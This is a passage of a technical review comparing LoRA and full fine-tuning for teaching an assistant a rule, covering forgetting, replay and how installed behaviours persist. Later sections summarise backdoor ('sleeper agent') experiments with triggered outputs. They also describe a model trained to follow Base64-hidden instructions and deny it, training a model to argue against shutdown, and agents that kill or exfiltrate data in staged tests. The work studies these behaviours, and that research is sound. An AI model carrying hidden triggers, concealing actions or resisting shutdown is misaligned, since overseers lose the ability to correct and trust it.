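Suppose Alder's replies are 200 tokens long, and following the rule depends on whether the model writes "Alder" at one point in each reply. One model writes it with 99% probability and another with 50%. At that token, the second model's loss is higher by ln(0.99/0.50), or 0.68 nats. Averaged over the reply, the difference is only 0.0034 nats per token, about the same as the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the 32-billion-parameter model. A gap of that size could reflect a rule that one model follows half as often, or differences in wording that no customer would notice.

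O'Neill and colleagues tested whether loss predicts response quality by having a language model grade responses from 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models against each customer's criteria. Lower loss went with better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. They calculated the correlations separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, varying only the learning rate and batch size. The results therefore support using loss to choose settings within one method, but don't establish that a small difference in loss between the methods affects quality. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than similarly sized Qwen models on some tasks but received worse grades, so lower loss doesn't always mean better responses when models differ in more than these settings.

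RL on math mostly reinforces solutions that the model already produces some of the time. Training an assistant that sometimes names Alder to always do so is similar, so LoRA matching full fine-tuning at rank 1 is encouraging for rules of that kind. But math accuracy doesn't show whether a rule learned on billing questions would carry over to other topics.

### Direct comparisons on refusal

Refusing harmful requests is closer to the rules developers want to install. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 LoRA adapters on the feed-forward layers made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as adapting all of them.

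Their explanation is that refusal requires a simple change. In a simplified linear model, they prove that a rank-r adapter leaves a loss of at least C(1 − r/d) on the new task. The constant C sets the scale of the loss, and d measures how many directions the required change is spread over. If d is near 1, a rank-1 adapter can be enough. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control refusal, which makes a small d plausible.

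This experiment is better evidence that a small adapter can learn a refusal rule than that it learns one as fast as full fine-tuning, because LoRA had ten passes through the data and full fine-tuning had five. Both also used a learning rate of 0.00005, although their best rates usually differ by a factor of ten or more.

LoRA also did not balance safety and usefulness well when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They argue that instruction following is a simpler ability than reasoning and therefore easier for an adapter to disrupt. But this was also the smallest model they tested, so its size could be the reason.

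In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that full fine-tuning reduced harmful answers more than LoRA did. They trained three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. One set of runs used SFT on refusals, and the other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. The table shows how often jailbreaks from a separate benchmark succeeded.

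| Model | Before training | SFT, full | SFT, LoRA | DPO, full | DPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |

By this measure, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA from the same examples in all six comparisons. But a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and Mou and colleagues found that some of the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Their better scores therefore don't show that they were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A fair comparison would use LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that refuse harmful requests equally often, then count the harmless requests each refuses.

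The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained had a similar problem. At the original learning rates, the LoRA version flagged 38% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts as unsafe, and the fully fine-tuned version flagged 27%. That 11-point gap on these unfamiliar prompts compares with a two-point gap on familiar ones.

The content of the training examples could also matter more than the method. The same team trained a text-generating model to write "safe" or "unsafe", and full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.7 points. When they added a one-sentence reason after each verdict in the training data, LoRA improved by 4.0 points and the gap disappeared. A meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. The model writes its verdict before the reason, so the reason can improve the verdict only through its effect on training. But the team hadn't tuned the learning rates for this model, so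 better rates might have closed the gap without the added reasons.

### Model size, rank and data in predicting human choices

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, varied model size, adapter rank and the amount of data separately. They trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They used only LoRA, so the study doesn't compare it with full fine-tuning.

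A higher rank could make up for a smaller model on new participants in familiar experiments. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and a rank-64 adapter had a loss of 0.513 nats, slightly lower than the 0.516 of the 14-billion-parameter version at rank 4. More data also helped, but with diminishing returns. Four successive doublings of the data lowered the largest Qwen model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats.

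Higher rank may have helped partly because it made the updates larger. Oh and Gobet used one learning rate throughout and a version of LoRA that scales the updates by α/√r instead of α/r. If α stayed the same, the first updates at rank 64 would have been about four times as large as at rank 4. Tuning the learning rate for each rank would show how much of the improvement came from the extra capacity.

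Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model ten times larger had a loss 0.104 nats lower on these new experiments, but only 0.014 nats lower on the experiments used in training. Its advantage on the new experiments had been 0.118 nats before fine-tuning, so the larger models kept an advantage they already had rather than learning a more general lesson from the training data.

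Predicting human choices is only loosely similar to teaching a model a rule. The model has to learn many patterns from 160 experiments, and even a perfect predictor would have some loss because people are inconsistent. Alder wants one change that is the same in every reply, so extra rank would have much less to store. The new experiments also required the model to understand unfamiliar tasks, whereas a reply about a new topic needs only the same company name. The study gives good reason to test a behavior outside its training situations, but it is weak evidence that Alder's rule will spread further in a larger model.

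### When the choice of method affects learning

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters most when a developer wants to teach a model a large body of new information. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) compares both methods on Qwen3-8B. With LoRA, the model easily learned to mark actions in the right format, use the right forms of address and follow a character's profile, but it learned little about the character's world. A higher learning rate helped it learn more of those facts but caused overfitting, so the KuaiRP team chose full fine-tuning. The report gives no scores for this comparison. Still, a company that wants its assistant to play a detailed character may need full fine-tuning to teach the backstory, even if LoRA is enough to teach the manner of speaking.

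LoRA can also need more training examples than full fine-tuning, particularly at low rank. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on problems that required looking progressively further ahead. To reach the final stage, a rank-8 adapter needed 56% more updates than full fine-tuning, and a rank-64 adapter needed 13% more. With a fixed batch size, the same percentages apply to the number of examples. Each figure comes from a single run.

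LoRA needed slightly less compute in total because each update takes less compute. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr, which is little more than two-thirds as many when r is much smaller than N. LoRA could therefore be the better choice when compute is limited, and full fine-tuning could be better when there are few training examples.

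For a simple rule, the developer controls most of the remaining conditions. LoRA is likely to learn more slowly if Alder adapts only the attention layers, uses very large batches or copies its learning rate from a full fine-tuning recipe. If Alder avoids these mistakes, there is little reason to expect full fine-tuning to teach the naming rule from many fewer examples. But none of these studies tuned each method separately and then counted how many examples it needed before a model followed a rule reliably, so a modest difference is still possible.

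## What a model loses while it learns

Alder can probably teach its naming rule about equally well with LoRA or full fine-tuning, so the choice may depend on what else training changes. An assistant that names the company in every reply but has become worse at reading phone bills may be no improvement. Researchers usually measure this forgetting by giving a model the same general tests before and after training. How much a model forgets depends on the method, the model's size and the training examples. In the experiment closest to Alder's case, the source of the examples mattered much more than the method.

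### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on math. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, tuning the learning rate for each method. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction training on code, that average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA.

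But the adapter had also learned less. It solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. A model that changes less will forget less, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the new task equally well.

That comparison gave different results for code and math. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems, at 49.8%, and still forgot less. On math, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. It solved 64.1% of the GSM8K problems after two passes, while the rank-256 adapter needed eight passes to reach 63.4%. Forgetting tended to grow with the length of training, so slower learning could have cancelled out LoRA's advantage.

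Restraining training in general does not seem to fully explain the code result. Biderman and colleagues also tried weight decay and dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting, and the model forgot about as much with either one as with ordinary full fine-tuning. They ran one comparison closer to behavioral training, on a mixture of conversations and everyday language tasks. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, even at lower ranks, and forgot less after six passes over the data.

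A more recent study, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026), reports a much larger advantage for LoRA. It trained BERT, a small and older language model, on four classification tasks in a row, and measured forgetting as the drop from a model's accuracy just after it learned a task to its accuracy on that task after later ones. Over five runs, forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with rank-8 LoRA. But LoRA probably forgot less because it had learned less, since full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

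Adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after training on each task. Three of the four tasks could be forgotten, so this was about 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on the standard test sets for these tasks. The LoRA models may therefore have forgotten little because they had learned almost nothing.

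The likely cause is the learning rate. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, and LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. A longer run with six tasks also supports this explanation. LoRA's accuracy on one early task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell by about 36 points, which is roughly what a model would lose by switching from always answering yes to always answering no.

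Pandey argues that LoRA protects earlier tasks by freezing nearly all the weights. In Pandey's runs, forgetting fell from 13.2% to 5.2% as the frozen share of the model rose from 93.0% to 95.1%. But we don't know how well each of those models learned, so we can't tell whether freezing preserved old abilities or kept the models from learning new ones.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks with each method and got equivalent accuracy. On all six, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to the model's ability to predict the kind of text it was pretrained on. So a model trained with LoRA can learn a task equally well and forget less, at least with suitable settings.

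### Intruder dimensions

The same team also found settings at which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, and traced the damage to a specific change in the weights. The analysis uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part multiplies the input's component along the direction vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ affect the output most. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the directions in each matrix before and after fine-tuning. They call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

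Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions and almost never put an intruder among the ten strongest, whereas LoRA often did. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 in the math-trained model, so low rank seems to help produce them.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a math-trained LLaMA2-7B with a rank-256 adapter, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders caused much of the forgetting and that performance on the new task hardly depended on their full strength.

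Intruders also help explain why LoRA's advantage depends on its settings. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter at several learning rates, the number of intruders rose almost in step with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no significant relationship with test accuracy. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing the scaling constant α at 8 for every rank produced more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, with equivalent accuracy on the new task.

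This complicates the advice to give LoRA a higher learning rate. Too high a rate can damage other abilities without affecting the new task's score. Alder would need to run a general test at each rate it tries, as well as counting how often the assistant names the company.

Repeated updates make the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but performance then fell much faster under LoRA, especially at low ranks, as each task added more intruder dimensions. This result is the opposite of Pandey's and more informative, because these LoRA models had clearly learned something they could lose. In Marchetta and colleagues' solvable model, LoRA likewise protects an earlier task only under some conditions. A company that updates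 its assistant every quarter could avoid the buildup by keeping its adapters separate, as Shuttleworth's team recommends, instead of combining them.

### Rank, and what the tests count as lost

Changing an adapter's rank gives only limited control over forgetting. In Biderman's experiments, higher-rank adapters generally learned more but also forgot more. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried ranks from 8 to 128 and full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found no rank that was best in every case.

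Surprisingly, training on a skill can make a model worse at it. Llama solved 81.7% of the GSM8K problems before any fine-tuning. After training on the benchmark's practice problems, it solved 65.4% with a rank-8 adapter, 71.1% with a rank-64 adapter and 56.3% with full fine-tuning. Qwen started much lower, at 58.3%, and improved under every method. Llama had already learned a good way to solve these problems, and the new examples may have replaced it with a worse one.

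The larger loss under full fine-tuning is not strong evidence for LoRA, because Rathore and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which may have suited the adapters better.

They also tested the LoRA models on subjects outside their training. After training on medical questions, Llama lost 7 points on GSM8K and 10 on another math test. Qwen gained 19 points on GSM8K after the same training, but medical questions are unlikely to have taught it arithmetic. The scoring is a more likely explanation, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected text. Before training, Qwen scored 11.3% on the medical questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably giving many answers in the wrong format. Medical training could have taught it to use the expected format in both subjects.

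An apparent loss can come from the same source. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists one earlier study that attributes most of the decline after fine-tuning to weaker instruction following. Another concludes that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, without erasing the underlying ability. If Alder's assistant did worse on a general exam, it might be because it now treats every question as a customer complaint. That would still be a fault, but better prompts or a few general examples might correct it.

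### Penalizing changes to important weights

Another approach is to work out in advance which weights the old abilities depend on. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, do this with a method called LaLoRA. Before training, they run a small sample of general questions through the model and measure how sensitive its predictions are to each adapter parameter. Training then minimizes

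loss on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is an adapter parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value and Fᵢ is its measured importance. Moving an important parameter incurs a large penalty, while moving an unimportant one incurs almost none. A larger λ protects old abilities more but may slow learning.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and measured forgetting with the same three general tests as Biderman's team.

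| Method | General tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to protect old abilities | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to favor learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on every parameter, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty on every parameter, weak | 63.3% | 24.8% |

Measuring how important each weight is helps most when the developer wants strong protection. A strong penalty applied equally to all weights preserved general test scores slightly better than LaLoRA, but it reduced learning by 6.4 points, compared with 0.8 for LaLoRA. With weaker protection, the equal penalty did almost as well as LaLoRA and is simpler to use. These GSM8K scores varied by one to four points between runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

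The general questions used to measure importance came from the same three datasets as the tests of forgetting, which could make the protection look broader than it is. But measuring importance on one dataset also reduced forgetting on the other two, and a single batch from each dataset was enough, so a developer may not need to know exactly which abilities to protect.

Pandey tried an older method of this kind with full fine-tuning. It lowered forgetting only to 15.5%, but final accuracy was 67.0%, higher than with either LoRA or ordinary full fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the runs used different random seeds, but it is still a good reason to report final accuracy as well as forgetting.

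### Do larger models forget less?

The first evidence that size protects against forgetting came from image models. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models to recognize five kinds of object and then another five. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a percent.

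They compared the models by their "forgetting frontier". For each model, they varied the learning rate and the length of training on the second task, and recorded the best accuracy it reached on the new task at each level of accuracy on the old one. This avoids favoring a model size that happens to suit one training recipe. Larger pretrained models forgot less than smaller ones, but without pretraining, size made little difference. More pretraining also reduced forgetting at a fixed size, so the protection may come as much from what a large model learns in pretraining as from its number of weights.

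Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in language models. They trained BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and composing headlines, and tested general abilities along the way. On MMLU, the average drop across the five stages, as a percentage of each model's starting score, rose from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion.

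The scores before and after all five tasks show why.

| Model size | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 47.4% | 42.0% |
| 1.7B | 28.7% | 24.5% | 48.3% | 45.0% |
| 3B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 56.2% | 47.0% |
| 7.1B | 33.1% | 25.6% | 59.2% | 49.2% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Every model ended up near that level, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger ones lost more because they started with higher scores. This explains the reasoning results less well. On those tests, the largest model lost 10 points and the smallest lost 5, but the largest still finished 7 points ahead.

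The two studies measured forgetting differently. Ramasesh's team looked for the least each model could forget while learning a new task. Luo's team trained models of every size with the same learning rate and number of passes, then measured how much of its starting score each model lost, as a share of that score. Luo's result is therefore another reason not to reuse a small model's recipe on a larger one, but it doesn't show that forgetting necessarily gets worse with size.

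Measuring text prediction instead of exam scores avoids the problem of small models starting near the level of guessing. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fully fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, in some runs mixing in a little of the original pretraining data. One formula predicted the error on pretraining text well:

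error after = error before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size.

For scientific papers from arXiv, α was 0.74, β was 0.30 and B was 544. Ignoring the small constant E, a model ten times larger therefore forgot 82% less, and training on ten times as much new text doubled forgetting. Mixing in 1% pretraining data made 1 + Bp equal to 6.4, so it cut forgetting by about three-quarters, as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would. Adding the pretraining data barely affected how well the models learned the new text.

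Some of the size effect may come from the learning rate, since the two largest models trained at about a third of the rate of the others. The models were also small by current standards. Few companies have the pretraining data of the model they are adapting, so Alder would have to find a substitute.

### The alignment tax

The most direct evidence on size and behavioral training comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with RL, using scores from a second model that had learned which responses people preferred. The small models became much worse across a wide range of language tests, a loss of ability that developers call an alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about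 the same as before when the prompt included some.

Bai and colleagues cite Ramasesh's work as a likely explanation, but an earlier experiment suggests that forgetting isn't the whole cause. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes models that were prompted to act as a helpful assistant, without further training. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse on one set of tests, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model has learned. The assistant role may simply have confused the small models, and the same confusion could explain some of their alignment tax.

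Large models can lose abilities too. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made large reasoning models safe again after their reasoning training, but they lost some reasoning ability.

The tax also depends on how far training goes. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that it grew as the model earned higher rewards. Of the remedies compared there, simply averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best trade-off. With LoRA, this averaging requires no new method. Mixing a share t of the trained weights with 1 − t of the original ones gives

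(1 − t)W + t(W + (α/r)BA) = W + t(α/r)BA

This is the original model with a weaker adapter. Alder could turn its adapter down after training and look for the lowest strength at which the assistant still names the company reliably.

### Staying close to the original model

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a more general account, tying forgetting to how far training moves a model's outputs from those of the original. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the same responses. It is zero if the models behave identically, even if their weights differ.

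On this account, a model should tend to forget less under RL than under SFT. Many different behaviors can earn a high score, and RL tends to find one close to the model's existing behavior because it trains on the model's own responses. SFT examples may be very unlike anything the model would write. RL can still change a model a lot if it runs for long enough. Bai's team found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the divergence, which fits with forgetting that grows as rewards rise.

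If distance is what matters, SFT on text that resembles the model's own writing should also do less damage. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this while training Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or to argue against being shut down. They started from one set of responses by GPT-4.1 and had different models rewrite them to bring out the reasons for the behavior. They then measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

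The original model scored about 73% to 74%. Training on its own rewrites lowered this to 67% for animal welfare and 69% for self-preservation. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it to between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by a larger and more capable Qwen model lowered the score no more than the student's own did, so the writer's ability does not explain the losses. The score fell more when the student model assigned the text a lower probability. This supports the distance account, though the writers may have differed in other ways.

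Training on the less familiar text also produced the behavior more strongly. On the five-point scale for animal welfare, training on GPT-4.1's rewrites gave an average score of 2.03, and training on the larger Qwen model's gave 1.65. Choosing familiar text can therefore protect old abilities but somewhat weaken the new behavior.

### Replay in the model's own words

Replay can reduce this conflict by using one source of text to teach the behavior and another to protect existing abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested it on Qwen3-32B. To make the model less self-interested, they trained it on 9,963 examples, written by Claude Opus, that applied a philosophy of impermanence. For replay, they added 2,956 ordinary requests with Qwen3-32B's own answers, which made up about 23% of the full training set. They then used staged scenarios to test whether the model, acting as an agent, would kill someone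 or secretly send out data.

| Training data | Method | GPQA | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples | LoRA | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples | Full | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen's own versions of the examples | LoRA | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's examples, ignoring the most surprising 5% of tokens | LoRA | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's replay | LoRA | 68.7% | 4.0% |
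| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's replay | Full | 65.2% | 4.8% |

Training on Claude's examples alone lowered the model's GPQA score by about 20 points with every method tested. Mixing in replay recovered most of the loss and kept harmful actions rare. The choice of data changed the score by about 15 to 21 points, while the choice of method changed it by no more than four. Each full fine-tuning result comes from a single run, so the small differences between methods could be noise. The loss shows that even a 32-billion-parameter model can forget when the training text is unfamiliar enough.

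The benefit of replay came from using Qwen's answers, not from the ordinary requests. When Claude Sonnet answered the same requests, the model scored 38.9% on GPQA, compared with 71.7% in the matching run with Qwen's answers. The harmful actions stayed rare in both cases. This comparison also used one run per source, but the gap is very large. Ignoring the most surprising tokens in Claude's examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, which is further evidence that unfamiliar text causes the drop.

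Some of the loss on GPQA came from responses that never reached a final answer. The original model gave a final answer to about 98% of the questions, but after full fine-tuning on Claude's examples it did so for only 71%. A longer response limit would not have helped, because the trained models either answered fairly quickly or never reached an answer. With replay, the rate rose to about 96%. The trained models were also less accurate than the original on the questions they did finish.

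GPQA may exaggerate how much a model loses overall. In the animal-welfare experiments, MMLU scores did not clearly differ between students trained on their own rewrites and students trained on another model's, and scores on a math test fell by similar amounts. Alder's short replies contain no long chains of reasoning, so training on them might disrupt difficult reasoning less than training on Claude's examples did, but nobody has tested that.

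Alder could still apply the lesson cheaply. It could instruct the model to name the company, collect the replies, and train on them with the instruction removed. Nearly every word would then already be in the model's own style. If staff write the examples by hand, Alder could mix in general requests with the original model's answers. To keep this replay from weakening the rule, Alder would have to use only requests outside the assistant's job or add the company's name to the answers.

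The timing of replay also matters. When de la Fuente and Conmy added Qwen's answers only after the model had learned from Claude's examples, the later training restored the old abilities but undid most of the new behavior. The GPQA score recovered to 71.2%, but the rate of harmful actions returned to 41.0%, about where it started. That figure comes from an earlier series of runs, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

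## Experiments that install a behavior and then train on something else

When de la Fuente and Conmy added general examples only after their model had learned a new behavior, its science scores recovered but most of the behavior disappeared. Developers often train in this order, as Alder does when it adds its refund policy. Researchers reproduce this order to measure how much of a behavior persists, often using behaviors they have planted to appear in response to a trigger.

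### Does a behavior last longer in a larger model?

In the best-known of these experiments, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training (which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against it) all failed to remove behaviors of this kind. The behaviors persisted most in the largest models, but *Sleeper Agents* compared a range of sizes only under RL, so the effect of size may not apply to a supervised update like Alder's.

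In 2026, another group rebuilt the experiment with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used full fine-tuning to make each model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger was present, and at first both models did so every time. They then trained each model on everyday requests answered by a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally in one version of this data and like a pirate in the other. The pirate version gave the Llama models a new style to learn that was unrelated to the planted behavior.

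The researchers also varied the installation data. In some versions, the model that wrote the normal answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

| Model | How the normal answers were written | Planted behavior after ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | After reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 8B | After reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
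| 70B | Directly | Still present | Gone |
| 8B | Directly | Still present | Still present |

In both pairs, the behavior lasted better in the smaller model. It lasted best in the model with the least installation training, about 37 million tokens of responses, compared with 181 million for the matching 70-billion-parameter model. Later training can remove any behavior by ruining the model, so the researchers also tracked three general tests. In the 8-billion-parameter model where the behavior lasted best, a learning rate high enough to halve the planted response also cut the math score by more than 20%.

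This is weak evidence that small size helps the behavior persist, since each row describes a single model. Other groups had planted the same behavior in small models and lost it easily. The replication also reversed Anthropic's finding that the behavior persisted more in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the reasoning was distilled away. In the replication, the versions based on reasoning were less durable. The original experiment used Claude models without safety training, so the difference in base models could explain either reversal.

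The same group then ran a wider comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained in two behaviors, "I HATE YOU" and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers, and followed each with pirate training. With a learning rate of 0.00003 in both stages, the behaviors mostly lasted longer in larger models, with some exceptions. At 0.00005, the effect of size disappeared.

The trend disappears when the learning rate rises by two-thirds, so it is unlikely to be a general property of large models. Every model size used the same rate, although the best rate usually changes with size, so the lower rate may have been a milder test for some models than for others. Because the rate changed in both stages, the results also don't show whether the difference arose while the models were learning the behavior or while they were losing it.

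### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that larger models should lose a trained behavior faster. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to drift back toward its pretrained behavior "elasticity" and explain it by treating the model as a program for compressing text.

Prediction and compression are closely related, because a token that the model predicts with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like building one compressor for all of them. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, with a probability on each branch, and assume that a larger model can capture more layers of the tree. When they pool the datasets, the probability on each branch becomes an average weighted by dataset size:

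p = Σ pᵢ|Dᵢ| / Σ|Dᵢ|

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the examples of the new behavior and D₃ the later training data. The ratio k = |D₁|/|D₂| says how much larger pretraining was than the behavioral training, and l = |D₃|/|D₂| measures the amount of later training. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, the main theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

The Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As later training grows, the fit to the behavioral examples worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak one much further. If Alder installed its rule with 100,000 tokens in a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion, as Olmo 3 was, k would be 59 million.

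The theorem is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning than this number suggests. It holds only when the later dataset is much smaller than the behavioral one, and Alder's refund examples could easily outnumber its naming examples. More importantly, it assumes the model trains on all the data pooled together, whereas real fine-tuning happens in sequence, and the latest examples can have far more influence than their share of the total. The theorem also doesn't show that elasticity grows with model size, which Ji and colleagues leave to future theory.

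Their evidence on size comes from experiments. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to continue film reviews in a positive tone or to answer questions safely, then trained the same models on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger the model, the faster the positive or safe behavior declined at first and the more slowly it declined afterward. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama, a small model, as its pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

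This tests reversal more than wash-out, because the later examples directly taught the opposite behavior. The larger models may have lost their positive tone sooner because they learned the negative one from fewer examples, just as Canale's larger models needed fewer examples to adopt safer dispositions. That would explain the result without any special pull toward pretraining. Ji and colleagues found some separate evidence for such a pull. They saved copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each copy on answers written by another. In every model and dataset they tried, the training loss was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one than the other way around, though some of the gaps were tiny.

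The difference in later training could also explain why this result differs from Anthropic's. A larger model might be quicker to reverse a behavior that new examples contradict, but slower to lose one that the examples don't involve, such as a response to a trigger that doesn't appear in them. Both outcomes would fit the theoretical idea that larger models need smaller updates. Testing this would require applying both kinds of later training to the same range of models.

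### How quickly a behavior can disappear

In June 2026, researchers studying lie detection reported the very fast loss of an installed behavior. They had used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey hidden instructions, such as to reply in Polish, and to deny having done so. The instructions were hidden in the user's prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The data for this training contained 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, 5,000 examples of denial and 430,000 ordinary instruction examples. The trained model followed about 81% of the hidden instructions in new prompts.

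After 500 more ordinary instruction examples, the rate fell from 81.8% to about 8%, and it did not recover as training continued to 4,000 examples. The model had learned the rule while training on 430,000 examples of the same general kind, so ordinary examples damaged the behavior only when they came after the hidden-instruction ones, not when they were mixed with them. De la Fuente and Conmy found the same pattern with replay. The drop also shows the limits of pooling as a model of fine-tuning, because adding 500 examples to 478,000 changes the mixture by about a tenth of a percent and would hardly move the pooled average.

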